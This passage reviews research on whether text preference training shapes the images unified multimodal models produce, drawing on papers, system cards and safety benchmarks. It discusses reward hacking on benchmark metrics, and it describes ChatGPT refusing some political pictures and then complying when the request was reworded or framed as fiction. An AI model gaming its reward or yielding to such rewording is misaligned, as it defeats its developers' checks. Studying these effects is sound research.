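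These gains seem to contradict Rao and Rachuri, who found that DPO on images slightly lowered Janus-Pro's CLIPScore. The choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement. Oh and colleagues used a CLIP-based score for prompts about actions and states, and it rose only from 0.311 to 0.316 in the model whose colour score rose by more than 0.3. They attribute the small change to the score's limited sensitivity, which is another reason to give little weight to Rao and Rachuri's result for training on written answers.

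Human taste can also get into a model's pictures without DPO or GRPO. Before training Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues removed pictures that their rating systems predicted to be unattractive. Tian and colleagues improved UniGen's GenEval score from 0.56 to 0.63 just by using better pictures, including synthetic ones, in supervised fine-tuning. If a synthetic picture comes from a generator that has had preference training, a model that learns to imitate the picture picks up some of the same preferences, even if its developer has never compared two images.

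### When the score rises and the pictures don't improve

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. An image model, for example, might give every picture the glossy lighting that its reward model scores highly.

A mild version of the problem appears in UniGen's results. Tian and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with only the 6,000 short prompts, whose pairs had been chosen using GenEval's metrics. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.73, and adding the other 12,000 pairs barely changed it (0.72, then 0.74). So nearly all of the improvement on GenEval came from pairs chosen with its own metrics. The pictures probably did improve, since training on those 6,000 pairs alone also raised the DPG-Bench score slightly, from 82.8 to 83.5. But the GenEval gain overstates how much better the model became at following prompts in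 general.

OSPO's gains also differ widely between benchmarks. Oh and colleagues modelled their training prompts on T2I-CompBench++, where the attribute score, an average of colour, shape and texture, rose from 0.42 to 0.76. The gains were far smaller on the other benchmarks, whose prompts didn't overlap with the training data.

Oh and colleagues' results for the separate losses are more worrying. With SimPO alone, the attribute score reached 0.78, the highest of any version, while GenEval fell from 0.796 to 0.785. That drop is tiny and could be chance, but the preference loss alone produced a large gain on the benchmark that resembled its training data and none on the one that didn't. GenEval rose to 0.83 only when they added the supervised loss, which slightly lowered the attribute score. So at least part of the apparent effect of preference training depends on imitation.

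An overall score can also rise while one of its components falls. The full version of OSPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro's overall DPG-Bench score from 83.8 to 85.6, but its score for relations between objects fell from 92.7 to 89.5.

Preference training can also reduce variety. The ideal solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each picture's probability by e^(r/β), so it shifts probability towards whatever scores higher, even if the difference has nothing to do with the request. Suppose a model draws a woman in 21% of its pictures of doctors. Nobody has expressed a preference about the gender of doctors, but a reward model meant to measure attractiveness scores the men half a point higher on average because of a quirk in its data. The share of women then falls to about 9% if β is 0.5, and to about 3% if β is 0.25.

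OpenAI measured this kind of variety in GPT-4o's pictures by generating 20 images for each prompt. Among prompts for a single person of unstated gender, 46% produced both men and women. In the other 54%, presumably, all 20 pictures showed the same gender. If each picture had a 21% chance of showing a woman, whatever the prompt, all 20 would show the same gender less than 1% of the time. So the mix of men and women depends on the prompt, and for many prompts the model consistently draws the same gender.

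Preference training could have caused this, but so could the pictures on the internet, and OpenAI didn't publish the same measurement from before post-training. Whatever post-training GPT-4o's images had, they were more varied than those of the older DALL·E 3. Only 35% of prompts gave both genders in DALL·E 3, and 52% gave more than one race, compared with 85% in GPT-4o.

### How OpenAI trained its image models

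Experiments on open models show that developers can use preferences to train how a model makes images, and that a fairly small amount of this training changes the pictures. It is harder to establish whether such training has shaped the images most people see.

OpenAI's published phrases, such as "aggressive post-training" and the whiteboard's "unified post-training stack", don't distinguish preference training from supervised fine-tuning. The launch post's credits are more informative, because they list Long Ouyang both among the core researchers and as the project's only "human data advisor". Ouyang was lead author on the 2022 InstructGPT paper, in which OpenAI used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions. His title as advisor implies that the image model learned from data that people produced for it, and he is an obvious person to ask about collecting preference comparisons. But InstructGPT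 also used human-written answers for supervised fine-tuning, so his expertise covers both kinds of data. A human data advisor might also help with collecting captions or corrections to faulty images.

OpenAI's *Le nouveau ChatGPT Images est disponible* (2025), the French announcement of GPT Image 1.5, names Bram Wallace and Senthil Purushwalkam among the research contributors. Both names also appear on the Diffusion-DPO paper. If they are the same people, the team included researchers who helped invent preference training for diffusion models. That makes it more likely that OpenAI used some version of it, though researchers often change topics when they change employers.

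One news report, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT’s image generation capabilities* (2025), states outright that after initial training, OpenAI used RLHF to refine "ChatGPT's output quality". The article gives no source for this, and it is unclear whether the sentence refers to the new images or to ChatGPT in general, in which case it would be true but not new. The article therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence from the credits.

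OpenAI's later documents don't settle the matter. The system card for Images 2.5 doesn't mention preference training, but that isn't much evidence that OpenAI didn't use it, because a company can leave a method out of a system card simply because it is standard.

OpenAI has probably trained an image model on preferences between pictures. The methods have been public for years, UniGen's gain took fewer than 300 updates, and the company apparently had the right people. But this is only an inference from what would have been sensible, and it doesn't show how much of this training there was or what the raters looked for.

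The A.V. Club's *Microsoft contracts humans to review Copilot's creepiest images*, from September 2026, describes contractors for Microsoft's assistant Copilot who judge which generated image best fulfils a user's prompt, even when the prompt is unpleasant. Companies can use judgments like these to train a model or only to evaluate it.

### What the rewards measure

The published rewards mostly measure the same few qualities. When Esser and colleagues had people compare Stable Diffusion 3 with other models, they asked which image followed the prompt more faithfully, which looked better and which spelled its text more accurately. On spelling, the instructions told raters to "Ignore other aspects," so raters had to prefer the more accurate spelling whatever the words said, as long as the prompt had asked for them. The developers used these questions for evaluation, not to collect training data,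 but the questions show what they counted as a better picture.

The automatic rewards are narrower still. Short prompts in UniGen's training set describe objects, their attributes and their relationships. Oh and colleagues' questions cover colours, shapes, textures, positions and actions. Neither reward includes a question about whether the picture is honest, kind or consistent with what the model would say in text.

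A chat model trained to decline requests like the one for the cruel caricature of a coworker gets a high reward for declining. An image model trained on prompt match gets its highest reward for the caricature that is most clearly of the coworker and most clearly cruel. Direct preference training could therefore make the image model better at following the prompt exactly, while the text model learns to decline some requests for pictures.

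Scoring images on how well they match the prompt also creates a problem for honesty. If a user asks for a photograph of a crowd at an event that never took place, the model can match the prompt perfectly only by producing a misleading image. Raters can mark an invented event in text as false, but an image scored on prompt match gets credit for showing one.

These rewards would probably put no pressure on self-description. Suppose a user asks a model to draw itself, and the scorer checks whether the picture is a portrait of an AI system. A cheerful robot and a chained one would both pass. Under GRPO, equal scores mean zero advantages, so training would leave the model's tendency to draw one or the other unchanged. An attractiveness score might still favour the cheerful robot if raters like bright colours and smiles. The portraits would then become happier because of a general taste in pictures,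 so they would not be evidence of what developers had taught the model about itself.

A developer could write a reward for any of these traits, since DPO and GRPO work with scores from any source, but it is hard to get a score that measures the trait. Tian and colleagues tested this by having UniGen choose the best of its own 20 pictures for each prompt. Asking it only whether the picture accurately represented the prompt gave no improvement (0.74 on GenEval with or without the question). Asking separate questions about the prompt's objects, numbers, colours and positions raised the GenEval score to 0.78. A prompt like "three red apples on a blue plate" is easy to break up this way, but it is much less clear which yes-or-no questions would establish that a self-portrait is honest.

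Rules about harmful content are easier to turn into a score, and OpenAI already has a model that could provide one. Its safety monitor reasons about the prompt and the finished picture to determine whether the picture breaks the company's content policies. In its system cards, OpenAI describes using the monitor to block pictures, which makes it a filter outside the image model. OpenAI hasn't said that it also trains the image model on the monitor's results, but if it does, the model's images have had direct training on safety rules, much as its text has.

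Demographic representation is the only trait of this kind that OpenAI has publicly said it wants to change in its images through post-training. It plans to add more diverse examples, which wouldn't require anyone to compare two pictures. There is no comparable statement about honesty, kindness or self-description, and for those traits a model's pictures may still depend on the side effects of its training on text.

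## The view that text training shapes images indirectly but deeply

On this view, a developer can change what a system draws without scoring any pictures, because a chat model carries the habits it learned in text into the prompts it writes for the image model. When a user asks for a cruel caricature of a coworker, a chat model trained to be kind may decline or write a prompt for a friendly cartoon. In the second case, the image model draws the friendly cartoon because it never receives the word "cruel".

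On this view, training image models directly makes text training matter more, because an image model rewarded for matching its prompts will reproduce whatever tone, people and setting the chat model writes into them.

Few people doubt that prompts affect images, but it is less clear how much of what a model learns from preference training on text carries over into the prompts and plans it writes. A stronger version of the view also includes effects through the weights that a unified model shares between text and images. On this version, if text training made the model write more gently, it would also draw more gently, even without writing a prompt or plan first.

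### Turning harmful requests into safe ones

The best-documented case is OpenAI's safety training. The company used to train its chat models to either comply fully with a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same details about igniting a firework compound remotely. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one worded like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded suspicious.

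Safe-completion training scores the answer instead of classifying the request. One reward model rates how well a written answer complies with the safety policy (s, from 0 to 1), another rates how helpful it is (h, also from 0 to 1), and the reward is

r = h × s

A safe alternative to what the user asked for can count as helpful. Suppose that a full answer to a dangerous question gets h = 0.9 and s = 0.1, a flat refusal gets h = 0.2 and s = 1, and a general explanation with safer suggestions gets h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards (h × s) are 0.09, 0.2 and 0.6, so training favours the general explanation.

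Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT to compare two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The version with safe-completion training gave safer answers to requests that could be either legitimate or harmful, and did about as well as the other on plainly malicious ones. The rewards and tests all applied to written answers.

A prompt for an image model is also text, so a chat model with this habit might write a safe prompt when a user asks for a harmful picture. But the habit might not carry over, because the reward models scored only the final answer and a plan for a picture is an intermediate step.

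OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) contains some evidence for this view. Testers wrote prompts meant to produce images that break OpenAI's policies, and ran them in instant mode and thinking mode. An automatic grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus was used as the result. The counts of rule-breaking images include those that OpenAI's filters would have blocked, so they reflect what the system drew.

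| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Broke policy, and the filters caught it | 658 (21.1%) | 406 (5.8%) |
| Broke policy, and the filters missed it | 27 (0.9%) | 58 (0.8%) |

Thinking mode broke policy less than a third as often, which OpenAI attributes to safe-completion training.

This is suggestive, but the two modes differ in other ways. Thinking mode also reasons, searches the web and uses other tools, and reasoning about a request might reveal that it is harmful even without any special training. OpenAI doesn't report results for a thinking model without safe-completion training, or for the instant mode given the thinking mode's written plans. If the training also scored images, part of the effect is direct.

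The size of the difference is uncertain too. OpenAI describes the 6,944 both as images generated and as "generation attempts", so it is unclear whether they include requests that the thinking model declined outright. If they don't, the comparison understates the effect of thinking mode.

The filters missed almost the same share of images in both modes, so nearly all the harmful images that thinking mode avoided were ones the filters would have caught. The prompt filter would have caught 77% of the rule-breaking images in instant mode but only 48% in thinking mode. Perhaps the thinking model rewrites requests when the wording reveals the harm, and the remaining harmful images come from requests that look innocent. If so, this is a limit we would expect of training that works through text.

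### Politics and stereotypes before the picture

A chat model can also pass on political leanings to images through the prompts it writes. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, compared ChatGPT's politics in text and in images. For each of 19 themes from a Pew Research Center political quiz, such as the size of government, they had GPT-4 write 20 short essays from a general perspective, 20 from a left-wing one and 20 from a right-wing one. They used a smaller language model to measure how similar the general essays were to the others, and found them closer to the left-wing essays on 13 themes and to the right-wing essays on four, with two ties.

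In January and February 2024, Motoki and colleagues asked ChatGPT for one picture of each theme from each perspective. DALL·E 3 drew the pictures from prompts that GPT-4 wrote. The researchers saved these prompts so they could check whether the politics were already in them.

GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, rated how similar the pictures were from 0 to 100. On average, it rated the general picture 24 points more similar to the left-wing picture than to the right-wing one. The gap was 27 points when GPT-4 compared the prompts instead, and 26 when Google's Gemini Pro did. The lean was about as large in the prompts as in the pictures, so DALL·E 3 may not have added any of its own.

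Motoki and colleagues also report that the lean was stronger in images than in text. That comparison is weaker because they measured similarity between essays and between pictures with different methods. They also used only one picture for each theme and perspective, and GPT-4 or GPT-4V did much of the judging of GPT-4's own output. Gemini's judgments conflicted with theirs on three themes, although the average gap was nearly the same.

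When Motoki and colleagues asked ChatGPT to draw themes from a right-wing perspective, it refused three: racial and ethnic equality, racial disparities, and acceptance of transgender people. It never refused a left-wing picture. It complied when they asked instead for a "moderate right-wing perspective", and when they had it write a scene about a researcher who requests the right-wing picture and then draw that picture. So the refusals depended on the wording of the request as well as the subject of the picture.

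The study is good evidence that a chat model's political leanings can affect images through the prompts it writes, but it doesn't establish that RLHF produced those leanings. Motoki and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that many such biases come from fine-tuning rather than the original training data, but they had no version of GPT-4 from before its preference training for comparison.

Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, studied demographic stereotypes in eight image systems. Four use a language model to read the prompt, and four use a simpler text encoder. The researchers gave each system 1,024 prompts, generated ten images per prompt, and measured how far the people in them were from an even mix of genders, ages, ethnicities and appearances. The systems with language models produced more skewed images. But the systems also differ in their image generators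 and training data, so the language model may not be the cause.

A better test keeps the image generator fixed and changes only the language model's instructions. Park and colleagues had each system's own language model write a new system prompt for every request. The model had to look for stereotypes the request might lead to and encourage variety in anything the user had left open. This reduced the skew and barely changed the GenEval score of one system, Qwen-Image (from 0.877 to 0.874).

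In these systems, the language model passes its internal representation of the prompt to the image generator, rather than a rewritten prompt. The effect is similar to that of passing written text, because the language model can still determine who will be in the picture before any drawing starts. Park and colleagues translated some of these representations back into words and found that the demographic details matched the pictures 64% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance. If 70% of the descriptions and 70% of the pictures showed men, and the two were unrelated, they would still match 58% of the time.

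Their prompts ranged from a bare occupation, such as "A botanist", to a long description that a language model wrote from it. The skew grew as the prompts became more detailed. For Qwen-Image, average similarity within a set of ten pictures rose from 0.895 for the bare occupations to 0.934 for the long descriptions. Some of this is unavoidable, since ten pictures drawn from one detailed description will look more alike than ten drawn from two words. Still, training a chat model to write detailed prompts can reduce variety in the images, even if no one intended it to.

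### How far the picture depends on the writing

Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, come closer to isolating the effect of the writing. They trained BAGEL to reason in text and then draw from that reasoning without access to the user's request, so the request could affect the picture only through what BAGEL had written.

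They used about 3,500 prompts and had BAGEL produce roughly 100 pieces of reasoning and pictures for each. A vision-language model scored how well each picture matched its prompt. In the training that followed, each example's loss had the weight

w = e^(5z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average. An example one standard deviation above the average therefore counts about 148 times as much as an average one. Chen and colleagues applied these weights to the reasoning only, to the pictures only, or to both. All the versions still trained on both the reasoning and the pictures.

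| Training | GenEval | Accuracy of lettering in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.020 |
| No weights (supervised fine-tuning) | 0.79 | 0.010 |
| Weights on the reasoning | 0.79 | 0.057 |
| Weights on the pictures | 0.80 | 0.077 |
| Weights on both | 0.83 | 0.189 |

Differences of 0.01 on GenEval mean little, because 11 runs of the original BAGEL scored from 0.769 to 0.790. The lettering scores are more informative. Favouring the better reasoning raised the lettering score from 0.010 to 0.057, nearly as much as favouring the better pictures did, and doing both raised it by more than the two separate gains combined.

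This is direct training because the scores came from pictures, even when the weights applied only to the reasoning. Still, the experiment shows that changing the reasoning a model tends to produce can improve its pictures. Text-only RLHF also changes what a model writes, but there is no particular reason its rewards would favour writing that leads to accurate lettering.

Relying on written reasoning can make images worse. The original BAGEL scored 0.244 for lettering when it drew without reasoning, about 12 times its score with reasoning. Chen and colleagues examined the reasoning of a closely related version of their trained model and found that it repeated all the words the user wanted in the picture only 36% of the time. The model can't letter a sign correctly if its reasoning leaves out the sign's words. But reasoning raised BAGEL's score from 0.52 to 0.70 on WISE, a test that requires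 knowledge of the world.

An edited fact is more likely to appear in the picture if the model writes it down first, and Gao and colleagues looked inside their models to find out why. They measured how far the signal from the language model to the image generator moved from its original direction (1 minus the cosine, so 0 means no change). In Ovis-U1, the edit moved the signal by 0.018 when the model drew directly and by 0.154 when it wrote an explanation first. The signal passes through a fixed layer that compresses it and may discard much of the effect of an edit to the weights. But the layer has to preserve the meaning of ordinary words, because the image generator relies on them.

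That could explain why the written-text route would be stronger than the shared-weight route, at least in models with a separate decoder. However, adding any paragraph would change the signal. Gao and colleagues didn't compare the edited model's explanation with one from the unedited model, so it is unclear how much of the larger shift came from the new fact.

### Concepts that writing and drawing share

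Text training can shape images through shared weights only if something in the network affects both writing and drawing. Edited facts rarely carry over to images through the weights alone, but moods and styles might. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) tested this in UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that predict text and image tokens with the same weights.

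They wrote 100 pairs of short sentences for each concept, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and recorded the network's internal state at the last word of each. The average difference between the two states is called a steering vector, v. While the model generates, the researchers add this vector to its internal state h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and direction of the push, towards happy or sad. Zeng and colleagues then added the vectors from text while the models were drawing. Another model compared each picture with one drawn without steering and judged which was happier. The researchers repeated the process with vectors from pairs of pictures for comparison.

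In UniAR, the text vectors had on average 84% of the effect of the picture vectors when added in the middle layers. Across all three models, the figure was 95% for emotion, 97% for cleanness and 106% for how chaotic a scene looked, but only 8% for left and right. The figures above 100% come mostly from Emu3.5 and Liquid, whose picture vectors were weak, so they don't show that text is generally the better source.

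Some vectors changed images in ways nobody had specified. A vector for formal language, derived from sentence pairs like "I need to go" and "I gotta go", made UniAR draw people in more formal clothes. A vector for the difference between English and French produced mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters.

This makes the bolder version of the view much more plausible. RLHF changes traits like emotion and formality in a chatbot's manner, and in these models a vector learned entirely from text can change them in pictures. But the researchers added the vector while the model was drawing, and text-only RLHF doesn't reward changes made during image generation.

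The models could easily distinguish pictures from sentences. In UniAR's middle layers, the average state for happy pictures was more than ten times closer to the average for sad pictures than to the average for happy sentences. Pictures and sentences occupy separate regions, but the direction from sad to happy is somewhat similar in both (a cosine of 0.47). Text training could teach the network to shift its state in that direction for both pictures and sentences, or only for sentences.

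Researchers find a model's refusal direction by taking its average internal state for requests it refuses and subtracting the average for requests it accepts. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, calculated this direction from text requests and used it on models that were captioning images. In most layers, strengthening it made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones.

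It also caused many mistakes. In one layer of Google's Gemma 3, it made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. The internal state for almost any image, safe or not, pointed partly in the refusal direction. D'Incà and colleagues corrected this by measuring the average state for randomly coloured images and subtracting it. With this correction, the direction separated safe images from unsafe ones much better, and the method also worked on video.

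All of these models produce only text. The experiment shows that refusal learned from text can apply to images given to a model as input, but a model that refuses to describe a violent image might still generate one.

*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) reports a related experiment with image generators. The researchers took safety directions from text models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and translated them into the internal spaces of several image generators using only harmless data. Steering with the translated directions reduced the share of unsafe images in every generator, though some translation methods lowered image quality more than others. The text models and image generators were separate, so training one would not have changed the other. Harm seems to be structured similarly enough in both kinds of model for researchers to transfer a safety direction deliberately,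 but that doesn't mean it transfers on its own.

### Training one kind of output and testing the other

A more direct test is to train a unified model on one kind of output, text or images, and see whether the other changes. Several studies have done this, but none used ordinary RLHF on a chatbot's tone or refusals.

In *Co-Reinforcement Learning for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Jiang, Si and colleagues (2025) ran a small comparison of four ways to train the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro with GRPO. They trained image generation and question answering separately, trained them separately and then merged the weights, alternated between them, and trained both together. The training set had 16,000 photos, each with a caption for the model to illustrate and a question for it to answer. They rewarded images by CLIPScore and answers by whether they were correct and in the right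 format.

Training each skill separately improved it less than expected, especially for drawing, and could make the other skill worse. Training both together worked best. Text rewards can therefore affect drawing in this model, but they may harm it.

The final model, ULM-R1, was trained on both skills jointly and then on each separately. Its GenEval score rose from 0.73 to 0.77, and its score for drawing the right number of objects rose from 0.51 to 0.71. In the joint stage, the model produced a picture and a written answer, and training adjusted both using one combined score. A dull picture could occasionally become more likely because the answer next to it was correct. But both stages also rewarded pictures directly, so ULM-R1's gains don't show that text training helped its drawing.

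Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UniMore*, separated the two more cleanly. They trained one copy of BAGEL to draw parts of photos from short phrases. They trained another to write captions and to give the correct caption a higher probability than captions with missing details, wrong details or an unrelated subject. This ranking resembles preference training, although simple rules made most of the worse captions and no person judged them.

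| Model | WISE (drawing) | UEval (text and images together) | MMStar (questions about images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BAGEL | 39.9 | 30.9 | 63.2 |
| Copy trained on pictures | 43.5 | 31.3 | 68.7 |
| Copy trained on captions | 39.7 | 30.5 | 70.4 |

Training on pictures improved answers to questions about images, but training on captions didn't improve overall scores for drawing. In a test with two objects of different colours, though, the copy trained on captions gave objects the right colours more often. So text training may have had a small, specific effect on pictures that the overall scores don't capture.

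Bai and colleagues then combined the copies by subtracting the original weights from each to get its update and adding both updates to the original model. The best result used the full picture update and only 2% of the caption update. With 20% of the caption update, the GenEval score in a small test fell from 75 to 64. An update learned entirely from writing captions can therefore change pictures a great deal. The caption-trained copy's near-normal WISE score suggests that the damage came from combining two updates never trained together.

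One of their baselines may show a much larger side effect. A version of BAGEL with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, whose pictures no one had rewarded or penalised, scored only 22.7 on WISE. Its scores on three tests of image understanding are identical to those of a version that learned only to reproduce correct captions, so the two are probably the same model. If so, learning to imitate captions badly damaged BAGEL's drawing, and adding the ranking avoided the damage.

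BAGEL is also a poor test of whether text training shapes images through shared weights, because it has separate weights for language and drawing, connected by attention. Janus-Pro shares much more of its weights between the two, and Bai and colleagues applied their method to it too, but they reported results only for the combined model.

Studies of demographic bias have the opposite problem. They find bias in weights that text and images share, but don't show which kind of training put it there. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, looked for the source of bias in VILA-U, a unified model. They first checked the part that turns images into tokens and back. It preserved gender accurately, and when a prompt named a group, the pictures nearly always showed that group. They then compared the image tokens the model produced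 for a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a professor", with those for prompts that named a gender. The neutral tokens were closest to those for whichever gender the model usually drew.

The paper concludes that the bias comes mainly from the language model. But VILA-U's language model also predicts image tokens, which it learned to do from pictures. Even if the bias is in the language model, it could have come from the pictures in its training data.

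Liu and colleagues also found that unified models showed little demographic bias when they interpreted images but a lot when they drew them, a pattern they call "partial alignment". If earlier training had made the models' answers fairer, little of that improvement seems to have transferred to their drawings through the shared weights. They reduced VILA-U's gender bias by 72%, but only by training it on pictures.

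## Whether image outputs break safety rules more often than text outputs

If training on text barely affects images, a system's images should break safety rules more often than its text. Most systems do show this gap. It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from training, because its size, and sometimes its direction, depends on the requests, the judges and the filters.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests commercial and open models with 6,802 requests for harmful output. In four of its seven tasks, the model produces an image: generating one from a prompt, editing one, combining two, or editing one over several turns. In the other three, the model writes text in response to a written request, an image or both. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) judged whether each output broke the benchmark's rules. The violation rate averages their verdicts and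 gives every category of harm equal weight.

| Model | Violation rate, drawing from a prompt | Violation rate, answering a written request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 36.4% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 54.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 50.3% |
| Show-o | 60.6% | 15.5% |
| Show-o2 | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 43.1% |

Of the 12 models that could produce both images and text, 11 broke safety rules more often in images. The exception was Nexus-GEN, an open unified model, whose two rates were nearly equal. Its rate fell to 19.4% in multi-turn image editing, less than half its rate on any text task. GPT-5 broke safety rules more often on all four image tasks (26.4% to 34.8%) than on any text task (5.5% to 12.7%).

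Lee and colleagues saw no refusals from the open models, yet in eight of the ten that could do both tasks, the image rate was 10 to 17 points higher than the text rate. Refusals in text can't explain that gap, so these models provide a rough baseline for Gemini and GPT-5. Gemini's gap is smaller, at about 8 points. GPT-5's is about 20 points, and its image rate is more than four times its text rate, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 times in those eight open models. The baseline is imperfect because safety training can make an answer milder without producing a refusal. But the test itself may produce a gap of about ten points, which would explain Gemini's gap more easily than GPT-5's.

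### Judges who are easier on text

Lee and colleagues also had people rate a sample of the outputs from GPT-5, Gemini and two Qwen models, one that generates images and one that generates text. A refusal scored 0, a harmless output 1, and a harmful one 2 or 3. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the average human rating and the average rating from the three judges correlated at 0.96.

A correlation that high means people and judges put the combinations in nearly the same order. They could still differ in how strict they are about pictures and about text, and the published averages show that they do:

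| System | Images, judges | Images, people | Text, judges | Text, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.69 |
| Qwen | 2.10 | 2.14 | 1.67 | 1.96 |

People rated the written answers 0.23 to 0.29 points riskier than the automatic judges did, but rated the images only 0.04 to 0.12 points riskier. Compared with people, the judges therefore underrate the risk of text more than that of images. On the human ratings, GPT-5's gap between images and text shrinks from about 0.4 to 0.3 points, and Gemini's written answers are clearly riskier than its images.

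The direction of the gap can also depend on the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Gemini's violation rate was 45.4% for images and 22.6% for text. With GPT-5 nano as the judge, it was 48.9% for images and 52.3% for text. Nexus-GEN's gap also changes direction between judges. GPT-5's violation rate was higher for images under every judge, and the smallest gap was 28.5% for images versus 12.3% for text.

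### Different requests and different rules

Lee and colleagues designed *UniSAFE* so that several tasks aim at the same harmful result, which makes those tasks easier to compare. The image tasks share 781 target pictures, but the text tasks share a separate set of 1,226 targets, so the design doesn't make image outputs easier to compare with text outputs. The categories also differ, since cybersecurity, privacy and scams appear only in the text tasks, where they make up a third of the overall score, while copyright and the use of people's likenesses appear only in the image tasks.

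Lee and colleagues also wrote their own rules for the benchmark, although they drew on company policies. A picture of someone brandishing a weapon counts as a violation even if it shows no injury, and this kind of non-graphic violence had one of the highest violation rates among images. OpenAI's 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's images generally allows violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts, so some of GPT-5's violations may be pictures that OpenAI allows.

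A second benchmark shows how much the choice of requests can matter. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, put together 2,939 harmful requests called Uni-SafeBench, taking the image prompts from one existing dataset and building the text prompts from another. Three of the models they tested also appear in the first table above. These are the shares of unsafe outputs in each benchmark:

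| Model | UniSAFE, images | UniSAFE, text | Uni-SafeBench, images | Uni-SafeBench, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 54.5% | 36.4% | 48.6% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 50.3% | 33.8% | 36.5% |
| Show-o2 | 65.8% | 54.1% | 34.1% | 10.6% |

BAGEL's images were 12 points safer than its text in Uni-SafeBench but 12 points less safe in the other benchmark. Other models in Uni-SafeBench had even larger gaps in favor of images. Emu3's output was safe for 71% of image requests and only 17% of text requests, and the figures for JanusFlow, a relative of Janus-Pro, were 76% and 16%. Someone who used only Uni-SafeBench might conclude that safety training works better on images.

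### Models too weak to do harm

A model can also score well on safety because it fails at the task. Show-o has the largest gap between image and text violation rates in *UniSAFE*, at 45 points, but its language model, Phi-1.5, is small and fairly weak. Show-o2, the next version, uses the stronger Qwen2.5. Its violation rate is much higher for text (54.1%, up from 15.5%) but only slightly higher for images (65.8%, up from 60.6%), which narrows the gap to about 12 points. Most of Show-o's gap therefore seems to have come from poor writing.

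Lee and colleagues report a similar pattern across four open models, including Show-o. The models that scored higher on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, also produced more harmful text (a correlation of 0.96, though four models are very few). The researchers suspect that limited ability also explains some low rates of harmful images, such as Nexus-GEN's when editing over several turns, because a model that doesn't follow the instructions often draws something harmless.

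In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,184 unsafe prompts to two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and five unified models, including BAGEL and Janus-Pro, with all outside filters turned off. The Stable Diffusion models looked safer, but on 50 prompts chosen for their complicated language, the main version produced a damaged image 80% of the time, usually a mess of pixels or stray lettering. The rate was 4.5% for BAGEL and zero for Janus-Pro. The classifier that scored the results labelled 99.4% of the damaged images as safe.

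Harmless versions of the same prompts also produced damaged images 75.5% of the time, so unsafe words didn't cause the damage. When Leng and colleagues translated another set of prompts into Chinese, both Stable Diffusion models got a perfect safety score because they couldn't interpret the requests. The 50 prompts were unusually hard, so the effect is probably smaller on ordinary ones. Still, a benchmark that counts only unsafe outputs can't distinguish a model that refuses to draw something from one that is unable to.

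Lee and colleagues introduced a "self-awareness score" to separate good behaviour from incompetence. They asked each model whether its own output was unsafe and counted how often its answer matched an outside judge's. Most models scored around 60%, which is poor because a model whose outputs are unsafe 60% of the time could get the same score by calling all of them unsafe.

GPT-5 had the lowest risk ratings but also a low self-awareness score. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that it is worse at recognising unsafe output than at avoiding it. However, the score measures only agreement with the judge, so GPT-5 would also lose points if it recognised what was in a picture but applied different rules from the judge's. The score therefore doesn't establish whether GPT-5's text training failed to give it a concept of harm that covers images.

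Open models are also limited as evidence about training because many have lost the safety training their language models once had. Peng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B responded safely to 98.1% of harmful text requests, but BAGEL, which its developers built from that model, did so only 51.4% of the time. The probability of starting an answer with a word that begins a refusal was 94% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 0.002% for BAGEL. Developers generally don't repeat the safety training after converting a chat model into a unified one. Because so little of that training remains in BAGEL's text, we can't learn much from its images about whether the training reaches image outputs.

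### Refusals and filters

GPT-5, the remaining model, has a large gap whichever judge is used, and weak writing doesn't explain it. Lee and colleagues distinguished model-level refusals, in which the model writes that it won't comply, from system-level refusals, in which the service blocks the request or returns an error. In the text tasks, most of GPT-5's refusals were model-level, whereas most of Gemini's were system-level. In the image tasks, all refusals by both systems were system-level.

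The text and image results reported for GPT-5 probably come from different models, since a GPT Image model draws the pictures in OpenAI's developer interface. For Gemini, Lee and colleagues state that they used Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures. A gap between two models with separate filters can't establish how far training spreads within one of them, including whether GPT-5's training to refuse in text carried over to its images.

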